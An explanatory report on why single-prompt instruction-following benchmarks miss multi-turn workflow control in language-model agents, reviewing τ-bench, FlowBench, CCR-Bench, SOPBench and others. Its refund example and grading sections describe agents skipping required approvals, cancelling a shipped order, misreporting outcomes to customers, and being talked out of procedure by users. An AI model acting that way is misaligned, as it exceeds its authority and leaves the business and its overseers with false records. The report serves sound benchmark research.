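# Why static instruction-following benchmarks miss multi-turn workflow control in language-model agents

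## What the two kinds of test ask a model to do

A language model takes text as input and produces text as output. Developers also use language models as agents. Software called a harness gives the model tools, carries out its tool calls and feeds the results back so that it can choose the next step. An agent handling customer service might read a complaint, query the order database, issue a refund and write to the customer. Researchers have built benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with fixed scoring rules, for models used on their own and for models used as agents.

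Many of the best-known instruction-following benchmarks are constraint tests, in which the prompt states constraints and a grader checks whether the text of a single response meets them. A workflow test has the model act over several steps in an environment that its actions change, such as a simulated shop or help desk. Researchers who build workflow tests tend to argue that constraint tests don't measure an agent's main skill. Others reply that obeying explicit constraints is worth measuring separately. A third group, mostly engineers, would have ordinary software control the workflow instead of the model. Much of this disagreement depends on exactly what each kind of test asks a model to do.

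### One prompt and a checking program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for constraint tests with a benchmark called IFEval. Human grading is slow and hard to reproduce, and a language model used as a grader may be wrong, so IFEval uses only "verifiable instructions", which a short program can check. Its 25 types of instruction include a minimum word count, a keyword that must appear a set number of times, output in all lower case, and no commas.

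They attached one to three of these instructions at random to a base request such as "write an essay". They then used a language model to remove prompts whose instructions clashed (five paragraphs in under twenty words, say) and to vary the phrasing, and edited the results by hand, which left 541 prompts. One of them asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so naming the wrong person doesn't affect the score.

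IFEval yields two main scores. The instruction-level score is the share of all instructions that the model followed. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. In this report, "strict success" refers to this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. (Zhou and colleagues use "strict" for literal matching of text, as opposed to a "loose" version that ignores stray formatting or an introductory line.) In November 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions and followed every instruction in 76.89% of the prompts.

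The gap between the two scores depends a good deal on how many constraints a prompt holds. IFEval averages about 1.5 constraints per prompt. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which takes its prompts from the instructions of 50 real agent applications, averages 11.9. On AGENTIF, OpenAI's o1-mini satisfied 59.8% of the individual constraints but satisfied all of the constraints in only 26.9% of the prompts. IFEval is still in use. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports scores on it and on IFBench, a newer and harder set with 58 constraint types.

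### A refund in both forms

A refund task can first be written as a constraint test. The prompt asks the model to write an email telling a customer that the shop has accepted their refund request, using at least 200 words and no commas. The test checks the word count and the absence of commas, so a 230-word email with one comma scores 50% at the instruction level and zero under strict success. There is no actual customer or order, and the prompt contains everything the model needs.

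In the workflow version the model is an agent for an online shop, with tools for looking up an order, cancelling it, opening a return, requesting a manager's approval and sending email. A structured request to one of these tools is a tool call. The shop's workflow, meaning its steps and the rules about their order and conditions, goes like this:

- Look up the order before doing anything else.
- If it has not shipped, cancel it, which pays the money back at once.
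- If it has shipped, open a return, which pays the money back when the parcel arrives.
- If the refund is above $500, obtain approval before cancelling or opening a return.

A customer asks for a refund on order 4417 without saying whether it has shipped or what it cost. The correct action depends on both facts, which are in the shop's database. Such facts make up the state.

Suppose order 4417 is a $620 bicycle trailer that shipped yesterday. In a careful run, the agent looks up the order, finds that it has shipped, requests approval, receives it, opens a return and emails the customer. In a careless run, the agent cancels the order immediately. The shop's software permits this, so the tool reports success, and the agent emails the customer. Both runs send exactly the same email, a polite 210-word note without commas telling the customer that the shop has accepted the request and that $620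 will go back to their card. The full record of each run, including its messages, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory.

| Record | After the careful run | After the careless run |
|---|---|---|
| Order 4417 | Shipped | Cancelled, though the parcel is on its way |
| Return | Open | None |
| Manager's approval | Granted | None |
| Refund | Waiting for the parcel | $620 paid |
| Email | 210 words, no commas | The same email |

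Both emails get full marks on the constraint test, and every sentence in them is true, but the shop has lost control of a $620 trailer in one of the two cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome, using the example of a booking agent that finishes by announcing "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

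### The contrast in notation

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a workflow test called ThinkingBox, with 507 tasks set in five fictional businesses. Their notation makes the difference precise. Each task is a tuple

x = (b₀, g, T, U, C).

Here b₀ is the initial content of the databases, g is what the user wants, and T is the set of tools. U is the simulated user (a language model playing the customer), and C is a list of checks c₁ to cₘ that the agent never receives. In the refund example, b₀ contains the row recording that order 4417 has shipped. The simulated user withholds some facts until the agent asks for them, because real customers often leave details out of their first message.

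At step t the agent has a history

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ),

in which each o is an observation, such as a customer's message or the result of a tool call, and each a is an action. An action is a message, a tool call or the decision to stop. One action together with whatever comes back makes up a turn. The action may also move the environment from state sₜ to a new state sₜ₊₁, and this is the transition. The agent has no direct access to sₜ. It must choose on the strength of hₜ alone, which is why Li and colleagues class the task as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice under incomplete information.

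When the attempt ends, at step n, the verdict is a product:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ.

Each check equals 1 or 0, so a single zero makes the product zero. A check's value depends on the final state sₙ, the side effects (everything that changed between start and finish, including things that should have stayed as they were) and, for some tasks, the agent's last message.

A constraint test fits the same notation as a special case with one observation o₀, the prompt, and one action a₀, the response. Its strict verdict is also a product, c₁(a₀) × … × cₘ(a₀), so both kinds of test use all-or-nothing scoring. One difference is that IFEval checks a string of text, while ThinkingBox checks a database.

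The other difference matters more. In a constraint test the author fixes every input, and all models receive the same 541 prompts. In a workflow test the author fixes only the start. Write π(a | h) for the probability that the model chooses action a after history h. The probability that the model arrives at a particular history hₜ is then the product, over all earlier steps k, of

π(aₖ | hₖ) × P(oₖ₊₁ | hₖ, aₖ).

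The environment determines the second factor, but the model determines the first, so what the model faces at step five depends on what it did at steps one to four. Two models can start with the same customer and be working on different tasks after three steps. The careless agent never has to decide what to do with a manager's reply, because it never asked for one. If it looks at the order later, it will find that the order has been cancelled, which is a different problem from the one the careful agent had.

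### Four features behind the word "static"

*CCR-Bench* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the constraints in mainstream instruction-following benchmarks as "static, one-off" and the tasks as "inherently stateless". This is fair but imprecise, because "static" combines four features that a test can have or lack independently.

The most obvious difference is having more than one turn. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) isolates it fairly well by splitting a complete instruction into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. With as few as two pieces, both models in this experiment lost a little ability and became much less reliable. Spreading an instruction over a conversation is therefore enough to hurt performance, even without a database or branching procedure.

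Some tests also keep state outside the text. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) simulates a phone. In one task, the user wants to send a text message while cellular service is off, but does not mention this and may not know it. The agent's attempt to send the message returns a connection error, and the agent has to switch the service on and try again. In a harder variant, the phone is also in low-battery mode, which prevents the agent from switching the service on, so it must turn that mode off first. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) starts command-line tasks with partial, outdated or conflicting files already in place. The widest gap it reports between models, from 17% to 90%, depended on whether the agent inspected what was already there before acting.

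A branch is a point where the correct next step depends on a condition. Constraint tests can contain conditions too, such as Qi and colleagues' example "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword paper". But these conditions concern the response or the prompt, so the model has all the information it needs while it writes. An agent must find out during the task whether order 4417 has shipped. A prompt that stated "the order has shipped" and asked for the next step would test whether the model can apply the rule, but not whether it would have checked the order's status. Some of Xue and colleagues' workflow tasks also contain unannounced sub-procedures, and the model must infer when to begin one and then return to the point where it left off.

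The remaining feature is that the model's own errors carry forward. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a "self-conditioning" effect, in which a model makes more mistakes when its history contains its earlier ones. Prompting models to verify their work did not fully fix this. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped a good deal in tests on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, but this only suits tasks in which old turns do not matter. A refund agent, for example, could lose the record of a manager's approval. Trimming the history also does not undo the model's actions, so a wrongly cancelled order stays cancelled in the database.

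Existing tests mix these features in different ways. Lu and colleagues point out that some tool-use benchmarks use prewritten dialogues. Such a test has many turns, but the model's mistakes don't affect later turns because the script supplies the earlier steps. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work from first-person video, converted 120 live tasks into static ones with the same scenes and goals. The static tasks showed a fixed sequence of images and withheld the results of actions and any later feedback from the user. All eight models scored higher on the static tasks. This clearly shows that the two forms differ, but the conversion removed several features at once, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them.

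### Grading the records or grading the route

A multi-step attempt can be graded on more than one thing. Final-state grading evaluates the records the attempt leaves behind, regardless of the steps taken. In the version that *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes, an agent solves a task if its final state is equivalent to a target state, which the test's author produces by running a correct sequence of tool calls. This approach is useful because a task can have many correct trajectories. An agent may ask the customer a question first, read the records in a different order, or recover from a failed call, and a grader that required one sequence would mark all of these as wrong.

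Final-state grading does not check the steps an agent took to reach the result. Suppose a third refund run involves an $80 order that has not shipped, and the agent cancels it at once without looking anything up. The records come out right by luck, so the attempt passes. Final-state grading can also miss what the agent tells the customer. In 477 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, the final message does not affect the verdict, so an agent could process a refund correctly, tell the customer that the shop had refused it, and pass.

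Procedure grading scores whether the agent carried out the required steps and checks properly along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call an attempt that reaches the right final state while breaking mandatory rules a "corrupt success". They sort an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and then compare these with each other and with the shop's policy:

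- Did the agent's actions obey the policy?
- Did it describe the policy to the customer accurately?
- Did it really do the things it claimed to have done?
- Do the prices, dates and other details it gave match what the tools returned?

Checking that the tool calls came in the right order cannot settle all of these, since some concern what the agent wrote. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) applies a narrower test that would catch the lucky cancellation. It checks whether the agent, before taking a consequential action, had established support for taking it on that specific record in its current state.

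Lu and colleagues offer something of a compromise, grading each attempt against milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. Milestones have to follow a set order only where the task requires it. In the phone example, the agent may look up the contact before or after switching on the service, but it must do both before sending the message. If a minefield event occurs, the whole attempt scores zero. For the refund, a lookup before any change would be a milestone, and cancelling a shipped order would be a minefield.

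Procedure grading is more work for the test writer, who has to decide in advance which steps are necessary. It also often needs a judge. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to assess the points that a simple program could not, which introduces the kind of fallible grader that IFEval was designed to avoid. Final-state grading can also go wrong when the test writer doesn't anticipate a good outcome. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

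### One success and repeated success

Language models vary from run to run, so one attempt at a task is weak evidence. Two measures account for this. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. Pass^k is easily confused with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rises with k while pass^k falls. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts.

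That calculation holds for one task. Over a whole benchmark, pass^k also depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. If an agent has a 75% chance of completing each of two tasks, its pass@1 is 75% and its pass^3 is 42%. If another agent always completes one task and completes the other half the time, its pass@1 is also 75%, but its pass^3 is about 56%, the average of 100% and 12.5%. The second agent is more predictable, and its developer knows which task not to give it. Real results look more like the second case. On ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 has a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. If every task had the same 66.5% chance of success, its pass^20 would be about 0.03%.

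## The case that constraint tests leave workflow control unmeasured

A constraint test would give the careful and the careless refund agent the same score, since both sent the same email. CCR-Bench (Xue et al., China Mobile, March 2026) makes this point more generally, arguing that researchers have made constraint tests harder mainly by adding constraints to the prompt. A model given twelve constraints has more to track than one given two, but both read everything at the start and reply once. Neither has to spread a task over several turns, plan a step based on the last result, choose a branch, or follow a procedure to the end. An agent that books flights or manages customer accounts does these things routinely, so a company that chose one by its constraint scores would have no direct evidence of how well it does much of its job.

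ThinkingBox's notation allows a stricter version of this argument. A constraint test samples only π(a | o₀), a model's response to a complete prompt. Workflow control depends on π(a | hₜ), the choice of action after a history of earlier actions and results. Two models could respond identically to every complete prompt and still differ in whether they look up an order before cancelling it. A model's score on complete prompts, however hard they are, therefore doesn't determine what it will do halfway through a task. This argument is purely logical, and it leaves open whether models that do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on the other.

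A static test can put a half-finished task in the prompt and ask for the next step. Like a prewritten dialogue, this tests π(a | hₜ), the model's choice of action a given history hₜ, only for histories that the test writer picked.

### An older complaint about missing branches

Similar complaints predate IFEval. Zhou, Yin and Neubig (2021), in *Hierarchical Control of Situated Agents through Natural Language*, worked with simulated household robots. In one of their benchmarks, IQA, an agent explores a room to answer questions such as whether there is a mug in the fridge. In another, ALFRED, it carries out chores such as heating an egg. They found that such benchmarks "often lack realistic and diverse conditional branching". For example, a real cook might use a microwave or an oven, and the oven might or might not already be hot.

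IQA and ALFRED were workflow tests in the sense used here, not constraint tests, because both had an agent act over many steps in an environment that its actions changed. An environment and a long series of steps are therefore not enough to test conditional decisions; the test must also include branches.

### τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) objected that agent benchmarks of the time often gave the agent all the information at the start, with no customer to question and no company rules to consult. Their team at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, built *τ-bench* (short for "Tool-Agent-User") to include both.

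τ-bench simulates two service desks. The retail desk has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline desk has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent cannot see these databases directly. It reads and changes them through tools, 15 for retail and 13 for the airline. It also receives a policy document with rules such as "each delivered order can be returned or exchanged only once" (in paraphrase). The tools enforce some rules themselves, so a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile produces an error. Other rules depend on the agent alone. The airline's baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

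GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. In one airline task, the customer wants to move a flight to a different city. The policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy tickets like this one, but the customer bought it less than 24 hours ago, so the agent may cancel it and book another. The right action depends on the fare class and the time of purchase, which the agent can find only by looking up the reservation.

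A retail task shows how the scoring works. A customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and to know both amounts. The order has already arrived, so the shop will process a return or an exchange but not both. The agent has to notice this, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both figures and return the bottle.

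The score for an attempt is

r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". This is final-state grading with a small check on the text, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge its limit: an agent can pass after processing a return without asking the customer to confirm, which the policy forbids.

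The method works only if each task has one correct outcome. If the instructions did not say which card Mei Davis preferred, the simulated customer might name a different one each time, and an agent that did nothing wrong would fail. The team therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the wording of every task with few or no successes for ambiguity. Later audits of τ-bench found faults that this process missed.

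τ-bench also introduced pass^k. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the number of ways to choose k successful attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of attempts at the retail tasks and 35.2% at the airline tasks, while GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded on 20.0% and 10.8%. GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was below 25%, meaning it completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks eight times in a row. Retail scores have since reached 89%, according to a developer's blog post, *CRAB-Bench and the Realistic User Problem* (2026), which also reports that the best model passed only 61% of the tasks in CRAB-Bench, a newer test.

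Two early experiments show how much of a τ-bench score comes from following the workflow. In the first, the team deleted the policy document. GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, while its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The retail rules are close to common sense, so an agent could pass most of the same tasks without reading them, which makes those tasks a poor test of whether a model follows rules. The airline rules are more arbitrary, so the agent depended much more on the document.

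In a review of 36 failed retail attempts by GPT-4o, the agent entered a wrong value in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information in about 55% of cases. For example, one customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent picked the wrong one. In 25%, the agent took the wrong kind of action, such as exchanging one item immediately when the policy allowed only one exchange per order. In 19%, it finished only part of the request. The last two groups look like failures of workflow control, but many in the first look more like failures of search or arithmetic, which a single prompt containing the inventory could also have revealed.

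### FlowBench and the difference a real history makes

*FlowBench* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the workflow itself. It covers 51 scenarios, from apartment searches to parcel delivery, and supplies each scenario's procedure as plain text, Python-like code, or a flowchart written in a text notation. In a further condition, the agent gets its tools but no procedure.

Human annotators and GPT-4 together wrote FlowBench's 536 sample conversations, which contain 5,313 turns. The benchmark is especially useful here because it scores models in two ways. In the turn-level version, the model receives the correct history up to some point and supplies the next action, as with a half-finished task pasted into a prompt. In the session-level version, the model talks to a simulated user from the beginning and must continue from the results of its own earlier choices.

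The turn-level and session-level versions both use an F1 score for tool calls, which combines the share of the model's calls that were right with the share of the required calls that it made. With flowcharts and a known scenario, GPT-4o scored 75.5 at the turn level and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 65.4, a gap of about 10 points. At the session level they scored 78.3 and 48.4, a gap of about 30. The grader matches calls somewhat differently in the two versions, so a model's turn-level score is not directly comparable with its own session-level score. But within each version both models were graded the same way, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell much further behind when its history was not corrected.

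The versions also produce different results when comparing formats for writing a procedure. At the turn level, flowcharts beat the next-best format by roughly 6 points for all three models tested. At the session level, their lead was only 1.1 points for GPT-4o and 3.0 for GPT-4 Turbo, and plain text scored slightly higher for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer who relied on the pasted histories would have overestimated the value of flowcharts. This is fairly direct evidence that static and live versions of a workflow task can produce different results, even when the static version includes a long history.

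GPT-4o's best session-level success rate was 43.2% when it knew which scenario applied and 40.9% when it had to choose among all the scenarios for its role. When it was given no procedure, the rates were 35.1% and 34.2%, respectively. As in τ-bench's retail tasks, much of the success came from what the model could work out without being told the procedure.

### How CCR-Bench builds its workflow tasks

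Xue and colleagues took FlowBench as their model and set out to make the procedures harder. CCR-Bench has 174 tasks, of which 64 are constraint tests, 40 come from a medical application and 70 test what they call "logical workflow control". Of these 70, 55 simulate realistic services:

- flight booking, real estate, customer service, an online game and a printer assistant, with ten tasks each;
- a data-processing workflow, with five.

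The other 15 are abstract puzzles, with five tasks each on finding a way through a maze, coloring the nodes of a tree and working through a World Cup tournament.

For each service, the team wrote a set of workflows as states and rules for moving between them, and built working tools. They then wrote customer profiles, each with a goal, the details the tools need, and trigger phrases that should start particular procedures. Experts wrote the ideal sequence of tool calls for each profile, and a script checks whether the final state matches the intended outcome. For the puzzles, a program generated the tasks and the answers.

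The tasks are difficult for four reasons. Workflows contain branches, and some also contain unannounced sub-workflows. In the refund shop, a customer might mention halfway through a return that they have moved, which should trigger the address-change procedure. Some tasks need tool calls that the procedure only implies. For example, if a customer wants the refund sent to "my usual card", the agent must first find out which card that is. The puzzles require very long sequences of steps, and one mistake makes the whole attempt fail.

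QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that is also one of the models tested, plays the customer in Chinese-language conversations. Its instructions make it moderately awkward. It may answer a question, ignore it and offer something else, revise an earlier answer, query the question, or be unable to reply. It should usually give one piece of information per message and may not state all its goals at once.

The agent's prompt contains the workflow as a flowchart. At every turn the agent must write down the node it came from, the condition that applies and the node it is now at, and it may make only one tool call. Because the flowchart already breaks the task into steps, the realistic tasks are a weak test of whether a model can do that unaided. They mainly test whether it can keep its place, read conditions correctly and notice when another procedure applies. Having to write down the current node probably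 helps it keep its place.

CCR-Bench scores each attempt with two measures. The task success rate (TSR) measures strict success, as the share of tasks that the model carried out exactly as specified, with every objective met. The task completion rate (TCR) gives partial credit. For the realistic tasks, it is the number of correct tool calls divided by the total, and for the puzzles, it counts correct maze steps, tree nodes or match results.

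### Results on the 70 tasks

Xue and colleagues tested eight models, all released in 2025 or earlier and now well behind the leading ones. Some write out a long chain of reasoning before each response. Qwen3-32B appears twice because it can run with or without this reasoning. The last two columns below are calculated from the scores the team reports for each scenario.

| Model | Reasoning | TSR | TCR | Realistic tasks passed (of 55) | Puzzles passed (of 15) |
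|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.700 | 0.844 | 36 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.529 | 0.800 | 30 | 7 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.514 | 0.768 | 25 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.400 | 0.644 | 24 | 4 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 0.386 | 0.693 | 24 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.386 | 0.657 | 25 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 0.329 | 0.631 | 23 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0.300 | 0.562 | 20 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.157 | 0.438 | 11 | 0 |

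Every model completed a much larger share of steps than of tasks. GPT-4.1 got 80% of the steps right but finished only 53% of the tasks. FlowBench had shown the same pattern, where GPT-4o met about 83% of users' goals but met every goal for fewer than half of the users. In a shop, an agent could have a high TCR and still skip the manager's approval.

Xue and colleagues' table contradicts their conclusion that reasoning models consistently beat the others. GPT-4.1 did not use reasoning, yet it outscored every reasoning model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two Qwen3-32B runs are much better evidence that reasoning helps, because only the reasoning changed between them. The model passed 11 tasks without reasoning and 27 with it.

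On the 55 realistic tasks, success was highest when the task required a chain of one to three tool calls, lower for four to six, and lowest for seven or more. Every model did worse on the 19 tasks with nested workflows than on the 36 without, and worse on the 14 tasks with implied tool calls than on the 41 in which the procedure stated every call.

### What the scores can and cannot support

The table's high constraint scores and low workflow scores don't prove that constraint tests miss something, because CCR-Bench found the reverse pattern. If a low score meant that researchers had neglected an ability, CCR-Bench would show that they had neglected constraints. The best strict score on its 64 constraint tests was 0.166, by o3-mini, far below the 0.700 that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved on the workflow tasks. Gemini ranked first on the workflows but last on the constraint tests, with 0.064.

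The team made the constraint tests hard by starting from difficult requests and picking kinds of constraint that leading models often break. Word limits caused many of the failures. Gemini kept to them 5.8% of the time, but satisfied every other type of constraint at least 81% of the time. A different selection would have produced different scores. GPT-4, for example, scored 77% on IFEval, which has shorter lists of simpler instructions.

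Likewise, τ-bench remained a workflow test when its retail scores rose from 61% to 89%, and a model that scored 100% would still have shown something that no constraint test can show. The case therefore depends on what the tasks require of a model, and the stricter argument about histories supports it regardless of the scores. FlowBench's comparison of pasted and live histories is better evidence than any table of low scores, because both versions used the same procedures.

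The scores in CCR-Bench are also less precise than three decimal places suggest. Gemini's 0.700 is 49 tasks out of 70, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 70) ≈ 0.11,

so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.81. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the tasks come from only nine scenarios and tasks within a scenario resemble each other. One task separates GPT-4.1 from o3-mini. Gemini leads GPT-4.1 by 12 tasks, but 6 of those are puzzles, which involve no customer at all. On the realistic tasks the score is 36 to 30, too close to establish which model is better.

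The results also don't show whether a model would succeed at the same task twice. The team averaged each metric over ten assessments, but every TSR in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 70. This suggests that they graded the same attempts ten times instead of running the models again.

Xue and colleagues do not compare nested and simple tasks of equal length, so their splits cannot separate the effect of control from that of length. Nested workflows and implied calls usually add tool calls. If each call carries some risk of error, tasks with nesting will fail more often even if nesting causes no special difficulty. This is a bigger problem than the size of the splits, though with 14 or 19 tasks on one side the margins of error exceed 20 points for a model near 50%. Yao and colleagues ran a test with the policy removed, but Xue and colleagues report no similar run without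 the flowchart, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's score came from following the procedure and how much from good guesses about how such services work.

### Procedures that a program can check

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by generating tasks automatically. (An SOP is a standard operating procedure. The hyphenated *SOP-Bench* (2025) is a different benchmark, based on industrial procedures.) SOPBench has seven customer-service domains, 167 tools and more than 900 test cases. The agent receives each procedure in ordinary language, and the grader uses a version written as program code.

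The first version of this work, *AgentOrca* (2025), explains the method in detail. An action such as scheduling a driving test has conditions attached. The user must be at least 16, must be eligible for the test and must have asked for a valid time slot. Conditions can combine in several ways:

- all of them must hold;
- any one is enough, as when a user may prove their identity with either a password or a social security number;
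- the agent must check them in a fixed order.

The generator then varies which conditions are true. In one case, all three hold and the agent should schedule the test. In another, the user is old enough and eligible but the slot is invalid, so the agent should refuse. The type of request stays the same while the correct action changes, so an agent that always helps or always refuses will fail a predictable share of the cases. CCR-Bench also has branches but does not vary them systematically.

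An attempt has to pass three tests. The program confirms that the agent took no action whose conditions were unmet. It compares the final database with the one that the coded procedure would have produced. It also turns the procedure into a directed graph, with an arrow from each required check to the action that depends on it, and verifies that the agent made the checks first. The agent that cancelled the $80 order without looking it up would pass the first two tests and fail the third. This method grades procedure without a language model as judge, which removes one source of error, but it only works for rules that someone can write as code.

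In SOPBench, the user by default makes the request in one message and then says nothing more. The agent still has to query the database, interpret the results and decide whether to act. With almost no conversation, SOPBench still tests whether the agent tracks state and follows the right branch, so the gap in constraint tests exists even when the user says little.

Li, Huang and colleagues tested 18 models on the current version of the benchmark. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, several other strong models passed 30% to 50% of the cases, and small models did much worse. Users could also easily persuade agents to ignore the procedure. The benchmark is still in use. Yu, Yin and colleagues ran six models on it in July 2026 for *Compile, Then Page*.

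The earlier version, with 663 tasks in five domains, also broke the failures down by type. Models rarely made malformed or mistaken tool calls. Their most common error was departing from the required sequence of checks, followed by misjudging whether the action was allowed. OpenAI's o1 passed 91.5% of the 130 healthcare tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 39.2%, so scores differed widely even though one model was close to the maximum. Most models also did worse as the number of conditions grew, but more conditions usually mean more checks to carry out, so the decline may reflect task length, as it may for the splits in CCR-Bench.

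## The case for testing instructions constraint by constraint

A grader like SOPBench's can detect that an agent skipped a required check, but not why, so failures with different causes get the same verdict. Suppose the refund agent opens a return for the $620 trailer without asking a manager. It may have misunderstood the $500 rule, the order tool may have left the price out of its reply, or the customer may have said, incorrectly, that a manager had already agreed.

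A constraint test removes most of the rival explanations for a failure. A prompt could state the rule, add that the order has shipped and cost $620, and ask for the next step. If the model answers "request approval", it can apply the rule, and the developer should look for the fault in the tools, the conversation or the model's memory of the rule. If it answers "open a return", better tools are unlikely to help. By contrast, many of the failures reviewed in the τ-bench paper look like failed searches or bad arithmetic, so a low score on that benchmark is weak evidence that a model ignores rules.

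Constraint tests are also easy to run and repeat. Every model gets the same prompts, and a program like IFEval's always scores the same text the same way. A workflow test needs working tools, a database and usually a simulated user, whose messages may differ from run to run.

Some researchers go further and treat constraint following as a foundation for multi-turn and agent tasks. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) calls the single-turn setting "the basis for the multi-turn instruction following ability", and Qi and colleagues argue that developers should measure basic instruction following before they build an agent. This is plausible for a particular rule, since a model that can't apply the $500 rule when a short prompt states it is unlikely to apply it at step twelve. It is less plausible for overall constraint scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on CCR-Bench's workflow tasks but last on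 its constraint tests, largely because it broke word limits, which have little to do with booking a flight.

### Constraints that build on each other

The complaint that constraint tests are "static, one-off" fits IFEval better than some of its successors. FollowBench, from 2024, has 820 instructions and covers five types of constraint, which *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* lists as content, situation, style, format and example. It adds constraints to a request one level at a time. A version for the refund shop might begin by asking for a polite email, then require it to be under 100 words, then also ban the word "unfortunately". The level at which a model starts to fail is more informative than a single score, because the base request stays the same. Many of these constraints are too open-ended for a simple program to check, so FollowBench uses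 a strong language model as a judge.

ComplexBench (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) varies how constraints relate to each other. Its 1,150 human-written instructions have about four constraints each. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes its scoring as a set of yes/no questions answered using fixed rules and GPT-4. In a chain, one part of the response has to come before another, which may depend on it, as in "summarize the complaint, then translate the summary into French." In a selection, a condition decides which instruction applies, as in "if the complaint mentions damage, apologize; otherwise, thank the customer." Nesting puts one structure inside another, so the branch for damaged goods might contain its own chain of steps.

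This improves on a flat list of constraints because a model that writes a good apology still fails if it chose the wrong branch. But the complaint is in the prompt, so the model never has to find out whether the goods were damaged.

### Constraints spread over a conversation

Multi-IF also extends IFEval, to 4,501 three-turn dialogues in eight languages, according to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025). Its developers expanded IFEval's English prompts into multi-turn sequences and translated them. Later turns add requirements, and models perform worse in those turns and in languages with non-Latin scripts. However, the user's messages are fixed in advance, so a poor first answer doesn't change the next request.

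Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StructFlowBench*, objected that dialogues like these just string single requests together, while a real user's messages depend on each other in recognizable ways. They identified six relations between turns: following up on the last answer, refining the last request, recalling something from further back, expanding a theme into subtopics, asking for a summary of several turns, and changing the subject. Every relation except the last creates its own constraint, so a judge checks whether a reply connects properly to the earlier conversation as well as whether it has the right format.

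StructFlowBench has 155 dialogues with 643 turns. Refinement was the hardest relation between turns for all 13 models. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest, satisfied 99% of follow-up constraints but only 80% of refinement constraints, and the weakest model satisfied 59%. This finding is useful for customer service, where people often correct what they have just said. However, the test gives every model a "golden context", a prewritten history with good answers, which makes the comparison fair but means no model has to recover from its own earlier reply.

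The same limit applies to a more recent result. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations of four to ten user turns, places one to three program-checked constraints in different turns, and scores only the last response. The length of the conversation had no detectable effect, and models satisfied constraints from the opening turn as often as those from the final one. Pass rates fell when models had to satisfy several constraints at once. On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, while the share of individual constraints satisfied stayed roughly level.

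This result contrasts with *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, in which splitting an instruction over as few as two turns made models much less reliable, but the set-ups differ. In that experiment the task arrived in pieces, so a model could commit to a wrong guess early on. In ComplexIF, strong models had already written the earlier replies. Models seem able to follow a format rule for ten turns when another model has kept the conversation on course.

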